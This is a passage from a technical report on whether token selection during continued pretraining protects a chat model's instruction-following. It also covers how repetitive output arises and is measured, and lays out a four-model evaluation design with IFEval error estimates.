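Earlier comparisons were more favourable to token selection. In the Token Cleaning experiments, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama base models on 50,000 examples from five instruction datasets. They used LoRA, trained for one pass and kept 60% of the tokens. *ssToken* used nearly the same setup. The table gives average scores in percent, over seven benchmarks for the Token Cleaning runs and ten for the ssToken runs. It shows the better version of Token Cleaning in each case.

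| Runs | No fine-tuning | All tokens | Random | Rho-1 | Token Cleaning | ssToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Token Cleaning | 44.2 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 53.0 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Token Cleaning | 50.4 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 59.2 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ssToken | 46.6 | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ssToken | 52.2 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |

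Rho-1 beat full tuning by 1.3 to 1.9 points in every row, and random selection scored 0.1 to 0.5 points below full tuning, as the argument about expected gradients predicts. Neither paper's main table reports the variation between runs, but the agreement between the two groups suggests that the gain on Llama models is real. The gain doesn't extend reliably to other families, since Rho-1 scored 0.5 points below full tuning on Mistral 7B and 1.2 points below it on Qwen2.5 7B.

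Much of the gain from token selection comes from very few benchmarks. In the ssToken runs on Llama-3.2-3B, Rho-1 beat full tuning by 11 points on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark, but by an average of only 0.2 points on the other nine. TyDiQA scores also vary for reasons other than token selection. Full tuning of the same model scored 49.6% in the Token Cleaning runs and 39.5% in the ssToken runs, a difference about as large as Rho-1's lead. For Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA accounted for more than two thirds of Token Cleaning's advantage over full tuning.

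*ssToken* attributes its gains on question-answering tests to better instruction-following. The later IFEval scores give this little support, since ssToken scored 0.8 points higher than full tuning on whole prompts but 1.3 points lower on single instructions. Answer style is a simpler explanation, because Pang and colleagues score TyDiQA by the overlap between the model's words and a reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer scores lower. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a capable chat model, scored only 21.6% on TyDiQA, about the same as the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B base model.

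Pang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for filtering. A token is mislabelled if it counts towards the loss and shouldn't, or the reverse. Suppose that cleaning lowers the share of mislabelled tokens from η to η̂ and keeps a fraction r of M tokens. Their upper bound on the error is then lower than for full tuning, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, when

$$\eta - \hat{\eta} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} - 1\right)$$

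Their dataset has about 16 million response tokens. With r = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is roughly 0.0002, so a filter that corrected one label in 5,000 would qualify. The bound therefore implies that almost any filter with some skill should help. But it counts only errors on the tokens that matter to the task, not abilities the model loses elsewhere.

### What a chat model does as the reference

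In Token Cleaning, Pang and colleagues normally made the reference model by fine-tuning the base model on 10,000 of their best examples. In one test relevant to chat models, they instead used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference model and repeated the Rho-1 run on Llama-3.2-3B.

| Benchmark | Usual reference, own score (%) | Rho-1 with it (%) | Chat reference, own score (%) | Rho-1 with it (%) |
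|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.9 | 57.1 | 68.2 | 57.0 |
| BoolQ | 74.8 | 77.4 | 84.0 | 75.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.6 | 45.4 | 51.8 | 46.1 |
| TyDiQA | 41.2 | 53.6 | 21.6 | 39.4 |

The chat model's 11-point advantage on MMLU, a test of knowledge, produced no improvement in the trained model, and results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, got slightly worse. But the chat model's low score on TyDiQA did carry over, leaving the trained model 10 points below full tuning. Pang and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the chat model and their data. If the TyDiQA score mostly reflects answer style, the filter passed on the reference model's style more readily than its knowledge, even though none of the training text was written by the reference model.

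This result fits the argument that the choice of reference model decides which habits SLM strengthens or weakens. It also suggests that a stronger reference model is not necessarily better, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single run on one benchmark.

Such preferences can build up in the version of Token Cleaning that updates its reference model. Over four rounds on Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA rose from 45.5% to 51.1% and TyDiQA from 50.1% to 56.4%, while MMLU fell from 57.3% to 56.2%. Pang and colleagues describe this as the rich getting richer. The reference model improves where it is already good, and its next selection favours those same areas.

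### From instruction data to raw text

The training text in all of these fine-tuning experiments contains example responses. A filter that drops 40% of response tokens still trains the model on the other 60%, and BRIDGE always keeps the end-of-sequence token in the loss. A maintenance manual contains no responses, so no selection of its tokens can reinforce the model's tendency to answer a request and then stop.

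The starting point matters just as much, because the Llama models here were base models. IFEval therefore measured how well they acquired instruction-following, which the technician's chat model already has. If a filter works partly by weakening the effect of training, it would slow both a base model's progress and a chat model's decline. The slightly lower IFEval scores that Wu and colleagues found with filtering could then mean that the filter would help a chat model keep its instruction-following during continued pretraining. The lower scores could equally reflect the loss of tokens that matter to answering, in which case there would be no such benefit.

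The fine-tuning runs are also short. One pass over Pang and colleagues' data covers about 16 million response tokens in roughly 1,040 updates. Jindal and colleagues trained their Llama 3 8B chat model on up to a billion tokens of news, and its IFEval score fell with each increase in training tokens. A filter can also behave differently later in a long run. In the BLADE experiments, Rho-1's excess losses had shrunk towards zero or turned negative for most tokens by 3,000 updates. With a fixed selection ratio, the filter must then keep many tokens that the model already predicts as well as the reference does.

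Pang and colleagues' version of Rho-1 filters tokens slightly differently from the original. It uses the unmodified base model and the reference model to score every token once, before training, whereas the original method, SLM, ranks tokens again in each batch.

ssToken couldn't run on a manual without changes, because half of its score depends on attention to a prompt. The other half would work, but it could be risky for a chat model. Retrospective excess loss favours tokens whose probability has already risen since the earlier copy. If that copy were the original chat model and the text were a manual, the filter would tend to keep the tokens on which the model had moved furthest from its chat behaviour, and train on them again.

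## How repetitive output arises and how it is measured

The technician also complained about repetition, which the token-selection experiments did not measure. The evidence on repetition comes from ordinary continued pretraining, fine-tuning and studies of how language models generate text. "Repetition" covers several failures, and a measure that detects one can miss another.

### Forms of repetition

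Suppose the technician asks how often to replace a pump's seal. These invented answers all go wrong:

| Form | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| One token repeated | Replace the seal seal seal seal seal seal … |
| Phrase or paragraph loop | Check the seal for wear. Check the seal for wear. Check the seal … |
| Prompt copied back | How often should I replace the seal? |
| Correct answer, then restatement | Every 2,000 hours. The seal therefore needs replacing after 2,000 hours of use. In short, plan on a new seal every 2,000 hours. … |

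The model keeps restating a correct answer in different words, when stopping after three words would have satisfied the technician. A weakened end-of-turn token could cause this failure. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) finds that forgetting is concentrated in the output weights of tokens that rarely appear in the new text.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Gemma 4 chat models for long factual lists. In one list of the 88 constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, but every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans. The numbering continued normally, so the text never repeated exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues call this a soft loop, as opposed to a tight loop, in which the same tokens recur in the same order.

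Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define the tight kind formally. A text w has entered a cycle of length n at position T if

$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \ge T$$

Neither the constellation list nor the restated answer meets this definition.

### Counting repetition

The usual measure counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. For an output of T tokens, the repeated n-gram rate is

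$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{U_n}{T-n+1}$$

where U_n is the number of different n-grams and T − n + 1 is the total number.

The answer "Isolate power before opening any pump housing. Check the seal. Check the seal. Check the seal." has 20 tokens if each word and full stop counts as one. It contains 17 four-token sequences, of which 11 are different, so rep-4 is 1 − 11/17 = 35%. If the model continued in the same way to a limit of 512 tokens, the answer would still have only 11 different sequences, now out of 509, and rep-4 would be 98%. The fault is the same in both cases. Two models' rep-4 rates are therefore comparable only if the models had the same length limit, and it helps to know how long their answers were.

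The score also depends on whether the count includes the prompt. A model that answers a question of ten different tokens by copying it once has a rep-4 of zero if the count covers only the answer, and 41% if it also covers the question.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, measure how much of an output its dominant n-gram accounts for:

$$\text{Coverage} = \max_g \frac{n \cdot c(g)}{T}$$

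Here c(g) is the number of times the n-gram g occurs. In the 20-token answer, "Check the seal." is four tokens long and occurs three times, so its coverage is 12/20 = 60%. The formula counts overlapping matches separately, so "seal" repeated 20 times would have a coverage of 340% for n = 4. This doesn't matter when only checking whether coverage exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues treat an output as degenerate if coverage reaches 30% for any n from 4 to 16, ignoring n-grams that occur only once. They report the percentage of outputs that are degenerate. This percentage shows how common looping outputs are, which an average rep-n can't show because a few looping outputs can produce the same average as many slightly repetitive ones.

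The simplest measure ignores the wording:

$$\text{Limit rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{outputs that reach the length limit without an end token}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

It can catch the restated answer, which the n-gram measures may miss. It also counts good answers that were cut off, so the length limit has to be high. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) record whether a model ended its output with an end token, moved on to a new topic or continued to the limit. A model that answers the technician and then invents another question counts as moving on to a new topic, even if it later stops.

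Lazaridis and colleagues wrote a program that looks for loops directly. It flags an output if a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end, or if four consecutive lines are identical once list numbers are removed. In a comparison with human judgements of 81 outputs, 88% of flagged outputs contained real loops, and the program found 82% of all loops.

### How a loop sustains itself

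People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, put the rate at 0.02% in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They placed up to 100 copies of a sentence in the context of a 750-million-parameter model trained on those articles, and measured the probability it gave to each token of the next copy. After a single repeat, more than 90% of the token probabilities had risen. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were already likely, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

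The original LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, behave the same way. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" and saw the probability of "A" rise from 0.03 to almost 1 in the 7B model. Repeated strings of random tokens also reached a probability close to 1. Even when only two neighbouring tokens recurred in otherwise random text, the probability of the second rose from about zero to 0.4 within several repeats. When other tokens separated the two, it rose to about 0.2.

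This tendency is useful in other settings, such as few-shot prompts. When every example has a letter after "Answer:", the model is more likely to answer with a letter too. Yan and colleagues trace the tendency to ordinary text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. Maintenance manuals repeat part names and warnings, so continued pretraining on them would presumably reinforce copying too.

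*Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes how this might work inside reasoning models. These models attend strongly to the most recent tokens. When those tokens are repeats, that attention rises abnormally and makes another repeat more likely. A loop may also build up before it is visible. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of models that listen and speak at the same time, found that the word dominating a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

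Identical loops can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon had a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia base model greedily continue the openings of 16,000 sentences. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases, and the looping tokens had a high probability from the first cycle. When they instead put two copies of the same looping text in the prompt, the probability started much lower and then rose steeply. The two situations also involved partly different attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. A remedy for one kind of loop might therefore work less well on another.

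### The arithmetic of staying in a loop

If a loop continues for another round with probability p, it lasts at least 20 more rounds with probability p²⁰. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 increases that probability from 36% to 82% and the average number of further rounds from 19 to 99.

If each round is ten tokens long, a p of 0.95 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.9949 per token, and a p of 0.99 to about 0.9990. This difference of 0.4 percentage points would barely affect the model's average loss or its multiple-choice scores, but it would more than double the share of loops that last 20 rounds. Real loops last longer than this calculation suggests, because p rises with each repeat.

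Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it cannot leave a repetitive loop by chance. The loop continues as long as its next token is the most probable one, even if that token's probability is only 0.4.

### Where loops begin

Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the tendency to stay in it:

$$P(\text{degenerate}) \le R \cdot \rho^{\,\ell}$$

R is the probability that the output enters a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in it for one more token, and ℓ is the number of consecutive steps needed to cross the coverage threshold. Halving R halves the bound, but a reduction in ρ applies at each of the ℓ steps. The formula accounts for only one entry, although an output that escapes the loop and falls back into it can become degenerate on the later entry.

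Their sampled outputs used top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens that together hold a given share of the probability, in this case 90%. If tokens that continue the loop have a total probability a within that set, and tokens that leave it have a total of e, then

$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}$$

With a at 0.80 and e at 0.10, the chance of staying in the loop for 20 more tokens is 9%. If training moves 0.08 of probability from the alternatives to the loop's token, the chance rises to 64%.

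Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations of Wikipedia text with a Llama model to test how much depends on the start of a loop. In each degenerate output, they went back to where the first loop began, replaced two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue from there.

| Decoding | Degenerate outputs before (%) | After changing two tokens (%) |
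|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Greedy | 26.6 | 10.8 |

The greedy result is more convincing because continuing greedily from the original tokens would have reproduced the same loop, so the whole drop must come from the two replacements. With sampling, a new random continuation might have avoided the loop even without the replacements, and the paper does not report how often that happens. Even under greedy decoding, about 40% of the degenerate outputs remained degenerate after the replacements.

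Lee and colleagues mainly study pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it. Pruned versions of the model, fine-tuned on Alpaca, produced degenerate text in 12% to 15% of sampled outputs and about 63% of greedy ones. They note that this can happen while perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) and task accuracy stay largely unchanged. Continued pretraining changes the weights differently, so these percentages don't apply to it, but the results show that a Llama model can become much more prone to loops with little change in its usual scores.

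### A Llama 2 chat model after a billion tokens of Chinese

Li and Lee's *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* has the most detailed measurements of repetition in a Llama chat model after continued pretraining. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages, computing the loss on every token. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is only about 250 updates.

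They also tried ten ways of limiting the changes to the model. Six froze some of the weights, and the other four used LoRA or (IA)³, each at two learning rates. (IA)³ learns to rescale some of the model's activations. The prompts were 2,000 sentences from TED talks, in English and Chinese. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, and sampling was close to greedy.

| Version | Chinese answers to Chinese prompts (%) | rep-4, English prompts (%) | rep-4, Chinese prompts (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA, English (%) | Toxicity, Chinese |
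|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.5 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 46.5 | 39.0 | 24.80 |
| Chat model | 1.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 46.6 | 44.6 | 0.22 |
| Chat, all weights trained | 83.5 | 13.7 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 5.74 |
| First 10 layers frozen | 89.2 | 13.5 | 59.9 | 49.1 | 41.7 | 7.12 |
| Last 10 layers frozen | 76.3 | 13.1 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 40.4 | 4.69 |
| Attention frozen | 58.5 | 11.6 | 40.1 | 48.9 | 41.6 | 3.15 |
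| Only attention trained | 62.0 | 13.4 | 44.1 | 48.4 | 40.8 | 3.27 |
| Feed-forward parts frozen | 63.8 | 12.5 | 44.3 | 49.4 | 40.9 | 3.31 |
| Only feed-forward parts trained | 58.6 | 11.9 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 41.3 | 3.39 |
| LoRA | 28.9 | 9.4 | 24.4 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 0.79 |
| LoRA, tenfold learning rate | 90.9 | 16.9 | 62.1 | 47.4 | 42.5 | 7.97 |
| (IA)³ | 1.1 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 0.17 |
| (IA)³, tenfold learning rate | 4.1 | 10.3 | 14.3 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 0.11 |

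Before training, the chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English. Afterwards, it answered mostly in Chinese but repeated itself heavily. When asked about Mexico City, for example, it repeatedly mentioned the city's long history and rich cultural resources in almost the same words.

The 11 trained versions rank in the same order by their share of Chinese answers as by repetition on Chinese prompts. If English answers had a rep-4 of about 10%, the averages imply a rep-4 of roughly 60% to 67% for Chinese answers in every version that gave many of them. Freezing parts of the model apparently made its Chinese answers less common but no less repetitive. The (IA)³ versions avoided most of the repetition because they hardly learned to answer in Chinese.

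The 10.3% figure comes almost entirely from English answers and the 55.2% figure mostly from Chinese answers, so the two aren't directly comparable. The Llama 2 tokenizer splits many Chinese characters into several tokens, which makes short repeats more likely by chance. That can't explain most of the increase, however, because the repetition rate for 20-token sequences also rose, from 0.8% to 42.2%.

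English prompts give a cleaner comparison, since nearly all the answers were in English before and after training. On these prompts, rep-4 rose from 8.0% to 13.7% and the rate for 20-token sequences rose from 0.5% to 2.9%. The second increase could mean that about one answer in 40 had turned into a loop, or that more answers repeated a long sentence once or twice.

The model's scores on knowledge tests changed little. Its MMLU score rose by 2.5 points and its score on a translated Chinese exam by half a point, while ARC-Challenge fell by 1.6 points and HellaSwag by 1 point. The paper's text describes most of the trained versions as better than the chat model on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, but its table shows most of them slightly worse. Truthfulness fell, and toxicity rose sharply in Chinese.

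### A partial return to base behaviour

The base model's much higher repetition rates fit the hypothesis that continued pretraining makes a chat model more like its base model. Ivgi and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama 2 and Llama 3. They asked the models for lists with more entries than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. On average, the chat versions repeated entries less often than the base versions, invented more entries, and were more likely to stop early.

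A return to base-model behaviour describes some of the damage to the trained Llama 2 model much better than the rest, because its behaviours moved towards the base model by different amounts, especially with English prompts. In English, full training closed 79% of the gap between the chat and base models on TruthfulQA, but only 7% of the gap in rep-4. English toxicity rose only from 0.03 to 0.05, compared with 20.30 for the base model. With Chinese prompts, training closed 65% of the gap in repetition and 22% of the gap in toxicity.

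The size of the repetition gap is also uncertain. Li and Lee counted n-grams over the prompt and answer together and did not report answer lengths. If the base model often continued to the 512-token limit while the chat model stopped earlier, length alone would have widened the gap. The prompts were sentences from talks, not requests, so the study doesn't measure instruction-following.

### Repetition in the training text

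The Chinese training text had a rep-4 of 14%, about a quarter of the fully trained model's rate on Chinese prompts. Models can amplify the repetition in their training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the passages in five text collections by rep-2, split each collection into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

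They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, on instruction data they had built from WikiText-103, and on a mixture of the two:

| Fine-tuning data | rep-2 of the data (%) | rep-2 of the output (%) | rep-4 of the output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8 | 38.5 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 15.1 | 8.9 |
| Alpaca and WikiText | 9.7 | 41.6 | 32.3 |
| WikiText | 10.3 | 54.1 | 36.8 |

Adding the WikiText data cancelled most of the improvement from Alpaca. The datasets also differ in content and style, so the table can't establish repetition as the cause. An experiment with GPT-2 provides stronger evidence. Hiding repeated sequences from the model's attention during training reduced the rep-2 of its output from 47% to 10%, whereas hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 38%. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 22 to 28.

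SLM might weaken this effect. When a manual repeats a warning, the chat model and the reference model should both predict the second copy well, so its excess loss will be close to zero and the filter will usually drop it from the loss. But the GPT-2 experiment worked by keeping the model from using repeated text as context, which SLM doesn't do, so the filter might not help much. No one appears to have tested whether it does.

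### Less repetition at near-zero training loss

Further training can reduce repetition. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20 passes over 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was almost zero. They measured the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens divided by the total, over the last 96 tokens of greedy continuations. The ratio rose from 34.5% to 62.6%, compared with 73.8% for human text. In TinyLlama it rose from 17.0% to 60.0%.

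Readers judged the Llama 3.1 continuations at least as good as the original text 42.9% of the time, up from 25.6%, but the model's perplexity on unfamiliar text rose from 36 to 389. A model can evidently become much less repetitive while getting much worse at predicting text, so validation loss is not a substitute for measuring repetition.

The retrained model was also more confident, as the average probability of its top token on human-written text rose from 48% to 74%. High confidence keeps a model in a loop only when the top token continues the loop, so it doesn't cause loops by itself.

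Carlsson and colleagues obtained a similar improvement with an image-generation model that had also produced repetitive patterns. They take this as strong evidence that repetition in natural language isn't the cause of loops in language models. But images also contain many repeated patterns, so the result doesn't rule out repetitive training data as a cause. The researchers did not test whether the retrained Llama models could follow instructions.

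### Llama-3.2-3B under reinforcement learning

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama-3.2-3B base model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favours those that score well. Its outputs typically began with a boxed final answer and then repeated themselves up to the 4,096-token limit. Even correct responses grew to an average of up to 4,096 tokens, so rewarding correctness was evidently not enough to discourage the repetition. Qwen2.5-3B, trained in the same way, produced reasoning that grew steadily longer but stayed coherent.

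The group then continued the Llama model's pretraining on 20 billion tokens before repeating the reinforcement learning. After training on FineMath-4plus, a set of mathematical web pages, the model still opened with a boxed answer and then repeated "Solution" statements until it reached the limit. The group describes no such behaviour after training on another mathematical collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro, which also led to larger gains in accuracy. Two corpora on the same subject can therefore have very different effects on repetition, at least in a base model that is later trained with reinforcement learning.

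In these runs, adding instruction data as 1% of a mixture of web pages and short worked solutions made response length grow more smoothly during reinforcement learning. The same share did not prevent a rapid increase in length when the worked solutions were long.

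## How to test for the loss of instruction-following

During continued pretraining, teams usually track the training loss, the perplexity on held-out domain text and perhaps a few-shot benchmark. All three can improve while a chat model gets worse at following instructions. A useful test must include requests for the model, an examination of its responses, and enough comparison models to show what caused any damage.

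### Why the usual figures can improve

Training loss and perplexity on maintenance manuals don't measure how well a model answers users. Zhang and colleagues chose each run's learning rate by checking that the loss fell, typically from about 10 to 1. The Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct run whose RepliQA score collapsed to 0.2 had passed this check.

SLM's training loss also covers a changing selection of tokens. Computing the loss on all tokens of the same held-out text makes the runs comparable, but that loss still doesn't measure chat behaviour.

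Few-shot examples can also hide the damage, as can benchmarks that only compare the probabilities of given options. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on short questions and answers about new facts. Scores fell by an average of 35 points across four benchmarks that require a written answer, and by 45 points on IFEval, one of the four. On MMLU, where they compared option probabilities, scores fell by an average of 0.4 points. None of the models was a Llama model, and this was fine-tuning on answers of about 30 tokens, so continued pretraining on manuals could change chat behaviour in other ways.

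Reasoning tests can't replace IFEval either. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, pretrained 720-million-parameter models on web pages selected in different ways, then instruction-tuned them for up to five passes. With chat-format prompts, the best average on seven reasoning tests was 46.6% for the model trained on randomly chosen pages and 51.2% for the model with the strongest selection. Their best IFEval scores were 35.9% and 36.8%. Fan and Jaggi conclude that the two abilities are independent. This conclusion is a little strong, because IFEval's sampling error of about two points could hide a modest link. Still, a clear gain in reasoning evidently doesn't always bring a clear gain in instruction-following.

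### The four-way comparison

The comparison described at the start, between an untouched chat model, a CLM copy and an SLM copy, needs a fourth model that trains on randomly selected tokens. For a run on 1 billion tokens with a selection ratio of 60%, the models would be:

| Model | Tokens read | Tokens in the loss | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched chat model | 0 | 0 | – |
| CLM | 1 billion | 1 billion | All |
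| Random | 1 billion | 600 million | Random 60% of each batch |
| SLM | 1 billion | 600 million | Top 60% by excess loss |

The three trained models share a starting checkpoint, documents, document order, number of steps, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The random run averages its loss over the selected tokens, as SLM does.

Without the random run, a difference between CLM and SLM could come from training on fewer tokens or from the choice of tokens. This is a serious concern because random masks prevented much of the forgetting in two of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. Other researchers have used the same control. In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026), a Qwen3 4B model scored 45.7% on competition mathematics problems when the paper's rule chose which tokens to mask, and 35.0% when the researchers masked 10% at random. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective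 for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) compared several rules that each kept 25% of tokens, including excess loss and random choice. Only the rule that kept the tokens with the highest loss consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers.

Suppose the IFEval scores are 70 for the untouched model, 55 for CLM, 60 for random selection and 50 for SLM (invented numbers, extending the earlier example).

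| Comparison | Difference | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched to CLM | −15 | Continued pretraining on this text damages the model |
| CLM to random | +5 | Leaving tokens out of the loss reduces the damage |
| Random to SLM | −10 | Choosing tokens by excess loss increases it |
| CLM to SLM | −5 | The filter does harm overall |

With only three models, the team would see that the filter lowered the score by 5 points but miss that its choice of tokens lowered it by 10. If random selection and SLM both scored 60, the filter would be protecting the model only by leaving tokens out. If SLM scored 65 instead, its choice of tokens would also have helped. If CLM barely damaged the model, the experiment could still reveal a harmful filter, but a protective one would have little damage to prevent.

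These conclusions apply to one reference model. A team considering a reference model trained on conversations needs a second SLM run to test it.

#### Equal text and equal trained tokens

Comparing CLM and SLM after both have processed 1 billion tokens keeps the text and the number of updates equal, which suits a team with a fixed collection of manuals. However, CLM has then trained on 1.67 times as many tokens, which alone might explain a greater loss of instruction-following.

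The team should therefore also compare the finished SLM model with the CLM model after 600 million tokens, when both have had the same number of tokens in the loss. At that point, though, CLM has made only 60% of the updates and seen only 60% of the text. If CLM scored 59 at 600 million tokens and 55 at 1 billion, and SLM finished at 58, SLM would look better on equal text but slightly worse on equal trained tokens. Its apparent protection of instruction-following could then come from training on fewer tokens. The random run matches SLM in both text and trained tokens, so it gives the clearest evidence about the choice of tokens.

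A model can also preserve its chat behaviour by learning very little. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, LoRA reduced the average decline on general benchmarks from 28.1 to 13.7 points, but it also cut the gain on questions about the new facts from 15.2 to 5.1 points. Each IFEval result should therefore be reported with a domain score.

### Measurements at each checkpoint

Nearly half of the IFEval loss that Jindal and colleagues measured came in the first 100 million tokens, so some checkpoints should come early. For a run of 1 billion tokens, checkpoints at 100 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1 billion would be reasonable. The 600 million checkpoint can also be used for the comparison on equal trained tokens. A mid-run model may look worse than a finished one because its learning rate is still high. Fan and Jaggi avoided this problem by copying the model before each test point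 and lowering the copy's learning rate to zero while the main run continued.

| Measurement | Method | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | All prompts in the model's own chat template, strict and loose scoring | Lower strict score on whole prompts |
| Domain and general questions | The same questions zero-shot and few-shot, with written answers | Zero-shot accuracy falls more than few-shot |
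| Valid answers | Share of answers in the requested form | Lower share |
| End-of-turn probability | Probability at the end of fixed, complete answers | Lower probability |
| Repetition | Repetition rates and limit rate under greedy decoding and sampling | Higher rates under either method |
| Answer length | Median length relative to the untouched model | A large change in either direction |

Few-shot examples should appear as earlier turns of the conversation, as in *Ambient LLMs* (2026). If few-shot accuracy holds while zero-shot accuracy falls, the model probably still has the knowledge but needs the examples to answer in the right form. The repetition tests should run every model with both decoding methods and the same length limit.

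Answer length is easy to record and tracks changes in instruction-following. Across 60 fine-tuned models, Shi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between relative answer length on IFEval and the change in score. On questions the original model had answered correctly, the fine-tuned models failed least often when their answers were within 25% of the original length. Much shorter and much longer answers failed far more often. Missed word counts alone don't explain the correlation, because pass rates fell by 11 points on length constraints but by at least 55 points on constraints such as formats and required endings.

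#### The rate of valid answers

Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, introduced a measure called Valid Output Recall (VOR). It is the share of outputs that use one of the permitted labels, whether or not the label is correct:

$$\text{VOR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i \in L)$$

Here ŷ_i is the model's output for question i, L is the set of permitted labels, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when ŷ_i is in L and 0 otherwise. Toukmaji and Flanigan adapted three base models, including Llama 2 7B, to five languages and tested them with few-shot prompts. The models with further training had lower VOR and higher perplexity than the same models with prompting alone, so they had become worse at both the language and using the requested labels. In a chat model trained on manuals, falling perplexity on the manuals combined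 with falling VOR on zero-shot questions would suggest a loss of instruction-following.

If a test counts invalid answers as wrong, accuracy is the product of two parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{VOR} \times \text{accuracy among valid answers}$$

Suppose that accuracy on pump questions drops from 60% to 38% while VOR falls from 95% to 60%. Accuracy among valid answers is then 63% both times, which suggests that the model kept its knowledge but stopped following the answer format. This isn't proof, because the questions it still answers validly may be easier. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the share of answers that a program couldn't extract on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 6% to 45%. That change alone would cut accuracy by about two fifths if accuracy among the extractable answers stayed the same.

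VOR cannot detect a model that answers "B" to every question, so it is useful only together with accuracy.

#### The probability of stopping

To measure a model's tendency to stop, the team first collects a few hundred complete answers from the original chat model and checks that they end sensibly. The team then runs each trained model on the same prompts and answers and records the probability it gives to the end-of-turn token after the last word. The trained models don't generate any text, so random sampling can't affect their results. It also helps to record this probability at sentence ends within the answers, because a rise there could make the model stop too soon.

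A drop in this probability can lengthen answers considerably. If a model that samples its output stops with the same probability p at the end of every sentence after the answer is complete, the average number of extra sentences is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This is 0.1 when p is 0.9, 1 when p is 0.5 and 19 when p is 0.05. Real probabilities vary between sentences, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the effect.

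### How small a drop IFEval can detect

IFEval's 541 prompts contain 834 instructions, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). For a pass rate p on n prompts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{541}} = 0.0186$$

A model with a 75% pass rate therefore has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 79%. If the team treats the scores of two such models as independent, the standard error of their difference is 2.6 points, so a drop of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance.

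Both models answer the same prompts, however, so the team can compare them prompt by prompt. If a share b of the prompts changes from pass to fail and a share c changes from fail to pass, the paired standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the score drops by 3 points. If 5% of prompts got worse and 2% got better, the standard error is 1.1 points and the drop is unlikely to be chance. If 12% got worse and 9% got better, the standard error is 2.0 points and the same drop is inconclusive. The average drop is the same in both cases, so the team needs to save the result for every prompt to tell them apart.

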